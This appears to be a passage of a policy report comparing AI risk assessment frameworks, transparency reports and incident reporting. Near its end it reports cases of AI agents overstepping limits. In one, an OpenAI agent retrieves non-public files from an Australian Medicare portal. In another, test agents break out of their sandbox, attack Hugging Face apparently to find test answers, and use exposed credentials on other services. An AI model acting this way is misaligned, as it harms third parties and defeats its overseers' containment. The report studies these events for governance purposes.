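MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) reported that larger developers tended to have more advanced ways to assess risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and shared information directly in contracts with their clients. This is reasonable for a small supplier whose clients are the people at risk, but the most useful information may then be in contracts that outsiders can't read.

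Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributed part of the wide variation between reports to the unstructured format. He also noted that companies emphasised the influence of EU legislation on how they govern AI. Companies may describe similar practices because they follow the same law, whether or not the Hiroshima code affected them.

Bogen and colleagues made the most thorough independent review. They read the 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and interviewed people who had designed the reporting framework or might use it. They found that the reports often don't describe the same kind of thing. Thirteen organisations wrote about practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policy with information on specific models, and one wrote mainly about models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as users of AI, while the other ten took a mixed or different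 approach. If one company describes its ethics committee and another how it tests a particular model, a reader can't tell which manages risk better.

The length of a report is no guide either. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, with Microsoft's the longest. TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company, submitted 43 pages, although it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Anthropic submitted 10 pages, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea submitted 14.

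Anthropic's report is short partly because its answers refer readers elsewhere. Asked how it defines and classifies AI risks, Anthropic (2025) wrote, "Please see the 'Risk Identification' section of our Transparency Hub". It answered the next question, on how it identifies and evaluates risks, in the same way. In 2026, a firm with fewer than ten employees said it assesses the risks of an AI agent by examining "which connectors and tools it can reach" and "what it could do without human action", according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*.

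These answers are to different questions in different years, so they don't show which organisation is more careful. A reader can learn something about the small firm's method from its report, whereas Anthropic's answer only links to another page, which the company can change after the OECD has checked the link. Anthropic's website may well contain much more detail than the small firm could provide. About a third of the 24 organisations used links extensively, some to add detail and others in place of an answer.

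Bogen and colleagues found that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than they could have. More generally, organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. The wording of the questions partly explains these gaps. Many questions asked whether an organisation did something but not how, so a company could answer a question on privacy by saying it had a privacy policy.

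The 2026 reports are easier to analyse than the earlier free-text reports. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Of those 26, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks and six do not. Only eight describe assessments that cover the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the setting in which it works. The UN's scientific panel had recommended this kind of assessment in July, so there is a fairly large gap between expert advice and reported practice.

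The count doesn't show how good the practices are. A company that runs a week of tests on every agent and one that holds a short meeting would both be among the 20.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen developers made a different kind of promise in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, xAI and Mistral also signed, though none of the three had filed a Hiroshima report by late 2025. Another signatory was the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.AI.

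Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, setting risk thresholds and explaining how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model below them, it would not develop or deploy that model. This is a firmer commitment than anything in the Hiroshima questionnaire, where organisations describe what they do but don't have to say what would make them stop developing or deploying a model.

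Companies have complied unevenly with the promise to publish. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks typically lack numerical limits on risk, so a company can meet the deadline and still decide for each model how much risk is too much.

The companies also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where information would increase risks or reveal commercial secrets. Disclosure falls short at Chinese developers, including Z.AI, according to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reported that the firm reviewed 857 models from nine companies. The companies had published model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, and nine of those had results available at or before launch.

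The 3.6% figure is a poor measure of compliance with the Seoul commitments because it includes models released as early as 2021, and most of the nine companies were not among the original signatories. Companies may also have tested models privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the analysis can't show that they do better. A more relevant finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. If Z.AI does assess these risks, outsiders have little way to compare its results with those of other developers.

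None of these reviews shows whether a company followed its own safety framework when deciding on a release. To judge that, a reviewer would need to know what the pre-release tests found, whether the results crossed a threshold, and who approved the release.

### Good writing and visible gaps

Unverified reports may reward good writing. Bogen and colleagues say that some smaller firms in the first round mixed promotion with substance and cited many standards to appear more mature than their size would suggest. A careful company that writes vaguely could look worse than a careless one with a good policy department. Reporting is also voluntary, so the companies that do it are probably better than average at managing risk, or at least at documenting it.

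Supporters can answer that a fixed format exposes gaps, and the figures on agents support this. An organisation that has never considered what its agents can access must say so, leave the practice unreported or make a false statement under its own name. Participants also reported internal benefits. A company filling in the questionnaire can discover that two departments each thought the other was responsible for something. These benefits are self-reported too, but they are plausible because writing down who does what often has this effect in large organisations.

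Joining takes fairly little extra work for a company that has already documented its practices for a regulator. In a mapping described in OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, the French AI safety centre CeSIA found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 refer to requirements that EU rules also cover. It judged 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, to be strongly or partially aligned with the EU rules. In the first round, smaller firms without legal staff needed time even to decide what to include, and version 2.0 should reduce that work.

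The reply is convincing about omissions, because readers can see when an organisation has left a practice out. It is weak on exaggeration, which is harder to spot and which tick-boxes make easier, since the organisation needn't invent any details. The format also puts little pressure on organisations that don't take part. Meta was absent from the first round, but a company choosing an AI supplier would learn nothing from that about the safety of Meta's models.

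Making the reports easier to compare might also drive some participants away. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations in 2025 and proposed a way to rank or score the reports. Bogen and colleagues report that companies objected. A company with strong practices should want readers to see how it differs from its rivals, but one that suspects it is behind has good reason to prefer free text.

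On balance, the reports are useful for showing what organisations claim to do and where they make no claims. They can help governments reach mutual understanding, and version 2.0 makes their descriptions of practice somewhat more comparable. They do not provide comparable risk assessments, because they rarely include test results or the limits a company used to judge those results.

### Turning reports into evidence of conduct

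The easiest improvement would be to tie each answer to something a reader can check. A company could name the model, give the date and result of its last test, and mark every practice as planned, on trial or in use. It could also report how often an assessment led it to delay or change a release. If a company reported 40 assessments and no delays or changes, readers could reasonably ask whether the assessments influence its decisions, though the figures alone wouldn't prove that they don't.

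Some of those figures would be sensitive, and small firms could not produce all of them. The OECD could reasonably ask more of the few companies that build frontier models than of a school or a small consultancy. Version 2.0 has separate questions for model developers, which makes this easier.

Bogen and colleagues want organisations to disclose whether anyone independent has audited parts of the report, who did it, when, and what they found. Readers could then tell which of the company's claims an auditor had examined. The audit's usefulness would still depend on the auditor having enough access, because someone who sees only policy documents can confirm that a policy exists but not that employees follow it.

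Incidents are a harder test of company reports, because investigators could compare what a company had reported about its controls with how those controls worked on the day. OpenAI, for example, filed a 30-page Hiroshima report in 2025, and in 2026 its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that voluntary investigations of such incidents have produced concrete lessons about building safer systems, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. The OECD already has a rule for removing organisations that act contrary to their reports, and a mismatch found by investigators would give it a basis for using the rule.

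Governments could also reward reporting when they buy AI systems. Bogen and colleagues suggest that members of the Friends Group count meaningful reports in a bidder's favour. This would encourage more companies to report, but without outside checks already in place, governments would be rewarding well-written reports whether or not they were accurate.

So far, governments have given more attention to participation than to verification. In February 2026, the co-chairs of GPAI's council, the ministers responsible for digital policy in Singapore and South Korea, summarised members' priorities for the reporting framework. Their summary listed accessibility, usability, scope and participation, but not verification (GPAI, 2026).

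## Comparing risk assessment frameworks line by line

Many organisations answer the Hiroshima questionnaire partly by naming a standard they follow. This answer only helps a reader who knows what the standard requires, and the main AI risk assessment frameworks require rather different things. They were written for different users and started from different harms.

| Framework | What its users assess | Intended users | Force |
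|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894, 42001 and 42005 | Risks to an organisation's objectives, and effects on people and society | Any organisation | Voluntary; auditors can certify a company against 42001 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Risks to individuals, organisations and society | Any organisation | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Large-scale risks from the most advanced general-purpose models | Developers of those models | Voluntary, but a recognised way to meet legal duties |
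| HUDERIA | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Public and private bodies | Guidance without legal effect |
| UNESCO's ethical impact assessment | Effects on the values in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics | Mainly public bodies that buy AI systems | Voluntary |

### Procedures for any organisation

ISO and the IEC are international bodies in which national standards organisations write technical standards together. They published ISO/IEC 23894 in 2023 to adapt ISO's general guidance on risk, ISO 31000, to AI. Under this guidance, an organisation first sets the scope of the assessment and its criteria for acceptable risk, then follows much the same steps as the pharmacy chain in the earlier example. It consults the people concerned and keeps records throughout.

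ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally those of the organisation doing the assessment. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the ISO definition, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans might list lawsuits and lost customers as its main risks, and would count the harm to an applicant it wrongly turns down only if fair treatment is one of its objectives. Under the EU definition, the bank would start with the harm to the applicant.

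Two later standards partly close this gap. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and checks through which a company controls its use of AI. The company must assess and treat risks and examine how its systems could affect individuals and society. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on examining those effects. Companies that follow it describe the system, its intended uses and foreseeable misuses, the people it affects, and the likely benefits and harms.

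Auditors can certify a company only against 42001, because the other two standards are guidance. A certificate shows that an auditor found the company's process adequate, but not how often the company's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" applies throughout and covers setting policies and assigning responsibilities. "Map" covers describing the setting in which an organisation will use the system and what could go wrong there. "Measure" covers analysing and testing those risks, and "manage" covers ranking and responding to them. Users also consider seven groups of characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, privacy and fairness.

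NIST wrote the framework for every sector and left the level of acceptable risk to each organisation. Two pharmacy chains could therefore both follow it faithfully even if one tolerated a single dangerous case a year and the other fifty.

### Assessments that start from people's rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, starts risk assessment with the person affected. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) has four elements, which users can reorder or adopt only in part.

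Users begin with a context-based risk analysis. They look for risk factors in the system's purpose, design and expected use, then map the rights it could affect. If the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, they can end the assessment there, and if it is incompatible with human rights, they should not build it. They also consider whether existing technology would solve the problem better than AI, a step missing from many technical assessments.

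They then consult the people the system might affect, assess its impact in detail, and write a plan to reduce the harm and give victims a remedy.

HUDERIA's users judge each potential harm by four variables: scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility (how far the victims can return to their earlier situation) and probability. Users also consider how heavily the harm falls on particular groups. For example, an AI model that allocates public benefits might affect a small share of the population but a large share of poor people, which a national average would hide.

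HUDERIA's last step, combining the four variables into a risk rating, makes results hard to compare because the Council of Europe lets authorities or project teams choose the method. Suppose two ministries agree that a wrong decision is unlikely but would do serious, irreversible harm to a few people. One averages the variables and rates the risk moderate. The other rates any serious, irreversible harm as high. Both have followed HUDERIA, but a reader who sees only the ratings would wrongly conclude that the ministries had found different facts.

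UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, published its ethical impact assessment in 2023. Officials first answer questions about what the system is for, whether AI is a proportionate way to do it, and whom it will affect. They then work through the principles in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, such as safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight and transparency. For each principle, they describe their procedures and the good or bad effects they expect. Much of the result is written answers, so anyone comparing two assessments has to read both.

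The method has broad political support. In September 2026, ministers and officials representing some 60 countries met in Riyadh and praised it as a practical tool, according to a joint statement by Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and an international centre for AI ethics, published in the Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026). They also encouraged UNESCO to help countries write national strategies suited to their circumstances, capacities and languages. This is sensible for a ministry buying its first AI system, but the more each country adapts the method, the harder the results are to compare.

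### The EU code for the most advanced models

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced models on the European market. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the code's drafters gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of such a model in 2025. They called the code a voluntary tool for complying with those duties. The code's safety and security chapter is the most detailed and the narrowest of the five procedures.

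The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out four steps that signatories complete before they place a model on the market.

1. **Identify.** A developer compiles a list of systemic risks the model could pose, drawing on past incidents and information about similar models. It also includes a fixed set of risks that every signatory has to examine. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.
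2. **Analyse.** The developer tests the model and gathers information from elsewhere, such as expert interviews and market studies. It then models how the risk could lead to harm and estimates the probability and severity.
3. **Judge.** It compares the results with criteria it has already written down and adds a safety margin for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people might get round.
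4. **Treat and repeat.** If the risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. It goes ahead only when it has judged the risk acceptable.

Signatories thus promise to use risk models, which the Network has left as an open question.

The code lets developers express their estimates in several formats. One developer may call a risk "moderate", while another may give a percentage range for the probability and a range in euros for the damage. Nobody can convert the word into the numbers or say which model is riskier.

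For the judging step, developers divide each risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, and at least one must be above the current model's level. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose how much risk is acceptable but must set the criteria in advance. This stops a developer from moving its limit just before a release. The developer can move it more easily between releases, because it may revise its framework as long as it records what changed and why.

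The code's main strength for comparison is the report that a developer sends to the European Commission's AI Office. The report includes all relevant test results, how the developer ran and scored the tests, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and the conditions under which the developer's reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. The developer also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out as much of the model's ability as they can.

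An institute with two such reports could do much of what the American, British and Singaporean testers did to reconcile their maths scores. But the reports go to the AI Office under EU confidentiality rules, so institutes in Tokyo or Ottawa can't count on seeing them. The code also requires developers to give some independent evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The AI Office has held a workshop on who should qualify, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

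### Texts that keep changing

The three ISO/IEC standards are complete, but several of the other texts are still changing. NIST is revising its framework, and in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These deletions leave the framework's four functions intact but affect which harms users are likely to look for. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency also published a generative AI version in 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure version in April 2026.

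The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* is incomplete. It dates member governments' approval of the methodology to February 2025 and the first set of practical resources to February 2026. When the Council printed the combined text in April, guidance on roles and on consulting the people affected was still to come.

The EU code has been in use since 2025, and its interpretation is still developing. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act, the law behind the code. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. The Commission expects developers to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This list covers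 the G7 ministers' examples of malicious use and goes well beyond them.

Within a month, the office sent developers its first formal questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) to 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The EU code differs from the other four frameworks because a regulator can use these powers to check whether a developer did what it described.

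The EU's GPAI Code of Practice is detailed but still leaves room for argument. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains how to interpret one of its commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It gives developers a detailed checklist for allocating these roles.

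The EU has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. The details come from technical standards written by CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. When the Commission cites one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes "harmonised", and authorities presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the law.

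The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything", a strong claim for a standard on management processes. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's briefing, confirms that the presumption of conformity applies only to the Act's article on quality management.

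The standard on risk management, prEN 18228, matters more for comparing assessments. It was still a draft when the Slovenian edition, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), came out in July. European bodies could have adopted ISO/IEC 23894 instead, but its definition of risk fits poorly with a law written to protect people from harm. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, so that the necessary standards can be ready.

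The drafting of the EU standards is hard to follow from outside. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Cost is also an obstacle for a small ministry that wants to compare all five frameworks, because ISO and the European bodies sell their standards. The NIST framework, the EU code and HUDERIA are free to download.

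### Shared terms and crosswalks

In an early attempt to align their approaches, the United States and the EU published a joint roadmap in December 2022 through the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers from both sides. The roadmap covered shared terms, cooperation on standards and measurement tools, and ways to track AI risks. The most concrete result was a list of 65 terms with definitions, published in May 2023 and updated in April 2024.

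A shared list of terms is useful because an American company and a European regulator that mean different things by "risk" can argue for a long time without noticing that they are discussing different questions. But governments that agree on the definition can still disagree about how much risk to accept. The roadmap came closer to mutual understanding than to mutual recognition, since it did not produce a joint test or threshold or oblige either side to accept the other's assessments.

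Governments can also stop using the same terms after agreeing on them. The Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", now appears in official names, and the American AI institute has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST has renamed its main AI web page *Super intelligence* (2017, last changed in September 2026), but the page still links to the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The new term may cause little trouble among specialists, but elsewhere "superintelligence" means an AI far more capable than any human, so a European reader could easily misunderstand an American assessment that uses it.

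NIST has also produced crosswalks that match its framework to others, including ISO/IEC 23894. It published one with Singapore in October 2023 for AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, and two with Japan in 2024 for Japan's guidelines for business.

Crosswalks are fairly easy to make because the procedures are so alike. A 2023 OECD comparison found that the main frameworks broadly share four steps: defining the scope, assessing risks, treating them and governing the process. A crosswalk could correctly match NIST's "measure" with the EU code's "analyse" and HUDERIA's "risk and impact assessment", but it would not show how different the work under each heading is.

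Crosswalks show least about the judging step, because users of all five frameworks can set their own limit for acceptable risk. A crosswalk can show that two frameworks both include an instruction to choose a limit, but not whether their users chose the same one.

Crosswalks also go out of date. The existing NIST crosswalks refer to a version of the framework that the agency is now replacing. If the new version omits misinformation, a row that matched it to the EU's "harmful manipulation" may no longer have an American entry. More crosswalks will probably follow. BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits, reports in *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments* that there is work to map HUDERIA to ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the OECD's. The Council of Europe does list compatibility with such frameworks among its aims.

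### A low score and a crossed limit

Two competent assessors can reach opposite conclusions about the same model because their frameworks use different kinds of limits. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that could help criminals shut down a country's hospital computers. The figures that follow are invented.

Agency A uses a risk matrix that multiplies severity by likelihood, each rated from 1 to 5. The attack gets the highest rating for severity and the lowest for likelihood, so it scores 5 × 1 = 5 out of 25. Agency A classifies scores up to 5 as low risk, 6 to 12 as moderate, and above 12 as high.

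Agency B uses a capability threshold. It has said it will act if a model completes at least 10 of 20 simulated attacks without human help. The model completes 13, so the agency declares the threshold crossed.

To find out why the agencies disagree, a third government needs to see how each reached its result. Agency A assumed that ten criminal groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack, that the model's safeguards would stop 98% of them, and that a group that got help would succeed 5% of the time. Each group's chance of success is then 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. If the groups act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. Agency A gives anything below 2% a likelihood score of 1.

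Agency B switched the safeguards off for its test. Without them, agency A's own figures give a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40% a year. On agency A's scale, a chance between 30% and 60% has a likelihood of 4, so the score would be 20 out of 25, a high risk. The two agencies largely agree about the model, but only agency A counted the safeguards. The Seoul ministers' threshold, like agency B's test, applied to risk before safeguards.

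The remaining question is whether the safeguards would stop 98% of the groups. If they stopped only 80%, the chance of a successful attack would be almost 10% a year. That is a likelihood of 2 on the agency's scale, which would give a score of 10, a moderate risk. The two agencies could investigate the 98% figure together, whereas they could have argued indefinitely about "low" and "crossed".

| Fact | What agency A needs to disclose | What agency B needs to disclose |
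|---|---|---|
| The harm | What a severity of 5 means in patients, days or euros | Which harm the limit is meant to prevent |
| The model | The version, and the safeguards it assumed | The version, and whether the safeguards were on |
| The evidence | The source of the 98% and the 5% | The tasks, tools, number of attempts and score |
| The attackers | How many there are, how skilled, and over what period | Why completing half the tasks would make them dangerous |
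| The starting point | How often they would succeed without the model | The same |
| The decision | What a low rating permits | What happens once a model crosses the limit |

Ideally, both agencies would also publish their estimates with and without safeguards. Developers who follow the EU code already have to make that comparison in their reports to the AI Office. They also have to set capability tiers, but may use a matrix for their estimates. A developer could therefore correctly report both a low matrix score and a crossed capability tier in the same document.

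Multiplying the severity and likelihood ratings treats them as if they were quantities. A fault that costs €10,000 and has an 80% chance of happening in a given year might score 1 × 5 = 5, the same as the hospital attack. The fault's expected cost is €8,000 a year. If the attack would cost €10 billion, its expected cost at 1% is €100 million, 12,500 times as much. Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that matrices can be worse than useless when the gravest events are also the rarest. This is often the case for frontier models.

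An agency can apply a capability threshold without guessing about criminals, but the result depends heavily on the test. If a model scores 65% on 20 tasks, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. The score is 15 points above the 50% limit, but by the usual 95% standard the agency couldn't rule out that it drew an easy set of tasks. The EU code's safety margin exists partly for such cases. An agency might act at 40%, for example, to reduce the chance of missing a model whose true rate is 50%.

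### Whether to set common thresholds

Real thresholds are at least as hard to compare. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a model reaches "high" cyber risk if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Meta's limit that year was a model that could break into a well-protected corporate network without human help, and Google DeepMind's was one that cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more.

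One of these limits concerns what a model automates, another what it can break into, and the third how much money it saves the attacker, so a model could cross one and not the others. Nobody can tell which company is strictest without testing the same models against all three.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds. They define a risk threshold as a direct limit on how much risk is acceptable, such as a cap on the increase in the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of damage. They argued that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because risk is what people care about, but harder to check reliably. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.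 Anderljung later became one of the vice-chairs who drafted the EU code, which takes a similar approach.

They also thought regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. That is persuasive, because the public bears much of the risk and a company that profits from a release has an interest in a high limit. But it doesn't follow that governments should agree on a common numerical limit now.

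The case for waiting is strongest for numerical limits. The Network's pilot showed that a common limit means little without a common test. If governments take two years to negotiate a limit, every new model might pass the benchmark it refers to by the time they sign. The estimates behind a risk threshold are also often little better than agency A's guess about ten criminal groups, and a treaty could make such a guess look much more solid than it is.

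Supporters of common thresholds can answer that waiting also has a drawback, because developers keep setting limits in the meantime, and competition affects where they set them. Some company frameworks contain "marginal risk" clauses, under which a developer considers only the danger its model adds to what is already available. Suppose the criminal groups would succeed 3% of the time with existing tools and 5% with a new model. The first developer to release such a model adds two percentage points. A second developer with an equally capable model can say its model adds nothing, because criminals already have the first one. Each release looks harmless, but the total risk has risen, and no developer counts itself responsible for more than a small part of the increase.

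In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories of the code that they may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). This restricts one way of relaxing a limit but does not set a common limit.

Frameworks may also converge without a treaty. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests frontier models, released a free template based mainly on the EU code, with sections on accepting risks and on when a developer expects to reach higher tiers. Developers who use it would describe their limits in the same order, though they could still set very different limits.

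On the evidence so far, it is too early for G7 governments to set a common numerical limit on risk, but they could agree on what each level of severity and likelihood means, and on giving every estimate both with and without safeguards. No country would have to accept another's limit. Companies might resist, because the figures would show how much their safety cases depend on safeguards that outsiders have rarely had the chance to test.

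## Incident records, alerts and crisis exercises

Incident records are useful for testing a risk assessment only if someone notices the harm, traces it to an AI system and tells the people who can act on it, possibly in another country.

In May 2024 the OECD published definitions to help governments classify AI incidents and hazards in the same way. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, property, communities, the environment, or human rights and other legally protected rights. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

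If the pharmacy chain's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the event is an incident if a customer takes the dose and falls ill, and a hazard if a pharmacist catches the error first. The chatbot's fault is the same in both cases, so anyone studying the chatbot should count both.

### News reports as data

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor collects cases from the press. A news-tracking service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and everything else. A small model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one checks the rest. The models then label the individual articles, and a vote among those labels can change the event's first label. Another model writes a summary, fills in details such as the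 country and type of harm, and checks whether the monitor already has the case.

The OECD gives two figures for the result, about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. That is roughly 3,650 to 11,000 a year, too wide a range to quote a single total with confidence.

Even an exact total would measure press coverage as well as harm. Suppose AI systems seriously harm 1,000 people in one year and newspapers report one case in 100, so the monitor lists 10. The next year the systems harm 800 people, but rogue AI is now front-page news and newspapers report three cases in 100. The monitor lists 24, so the count has more than doubled while the harm has fallen. (These figures are invented.)

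The monitor attaches articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to appear as a separate event, so a scandal that runs for months could be counted several times. Harms that no reporter hears about are not counted, and the OECD acknowledges that its cases are only a subset of the real total. It does not independently verify the articles. It also changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older cases, so a long-run trend may partly reflect the change.

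The models also do not always separate incidents from hazards. In September 2025 security researchers found a flaw in a ChatGPT agent that could have let attackers steal Gmail data, and OpenAI fixed it. Nobody had confirmed any theft. The OECD's entry, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), classifies the flaw as an incident because it led to "significant potential harm", but under the OECD's own definitions potential harm makes it a hazard.

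### The OECD's common report

People who were present at an AI incident can supply facts that a newspaper can't. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 items that a report to any government could contain. It starts with 88 candidates from four existing schemes, keeps 10 that appear in at least three of them, and adds 19 that fill gaps.

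Seven items are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the event, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The optional items include the date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, the organisation that built it and the number of people affected. A valid report could therefore leave out which model was involved. This makes reporting easy for the public, but an institute in another country would struggle to tell whether the same model is in use there. National authorities may make more items mandatory, and the system's name and version would be the obvious first choice.

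The framework has some political support, since officials from the European Commission, NIST and the American AI institute were among the co-chairs of the expert group that developed it. But it only sets a format for reports and does not require anyone to submit them.

### An agent in an Australian health portal

On 19 June 2026 (18 June in California), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of a test. It got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traced what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

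By 12 August, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and documented the case. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay between the two dates to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

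The Australian government then lost more time. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public rather than Services Australia's security centre, which works around the clock. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

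HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister met Sam Altman of OpenAI about a week before the email, a meeting that offered an easier way to pass on the news. On 5 September, MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide" on such events.

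Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was angry about the delay, but he said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Albanese later called the privacy consequences minor. A rapid government review concluded that the agent had broken no existing law. AI developers in Australia had no specific duty to report such events, and the review recommended creating one. Australia's institute belongs to the Network, but the Network compares testing methods and does not run an alert service, so the public inbox was the only channel left for a warning.

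### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently in search of the answers. OpenAI had let the tests continue after each earlier warning, according to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Agents first got past the company's barrier to the internet on 26 May, and its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July.

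OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face noticed and stopped it. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone using powerful autonomous AI had hacked it, and it reported the attack to the police, according to MyJoyOnline. The company did not yet know whose AI had been used. OpenAI worked that out on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the investigation, that the FBI knew of the attack before OpenAI noticed it.

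The first public account was also incomplete. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). A government that had assessed the event on 21 July would have had to redo its assessment a week later.

Hugging Face reported the incident through an ordinary channel, the police. It is less clear what OpenAI told American authorities. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had informed the bureau. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, under a law that had no American federal equivalent.

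### Reporting duties and their deadlines

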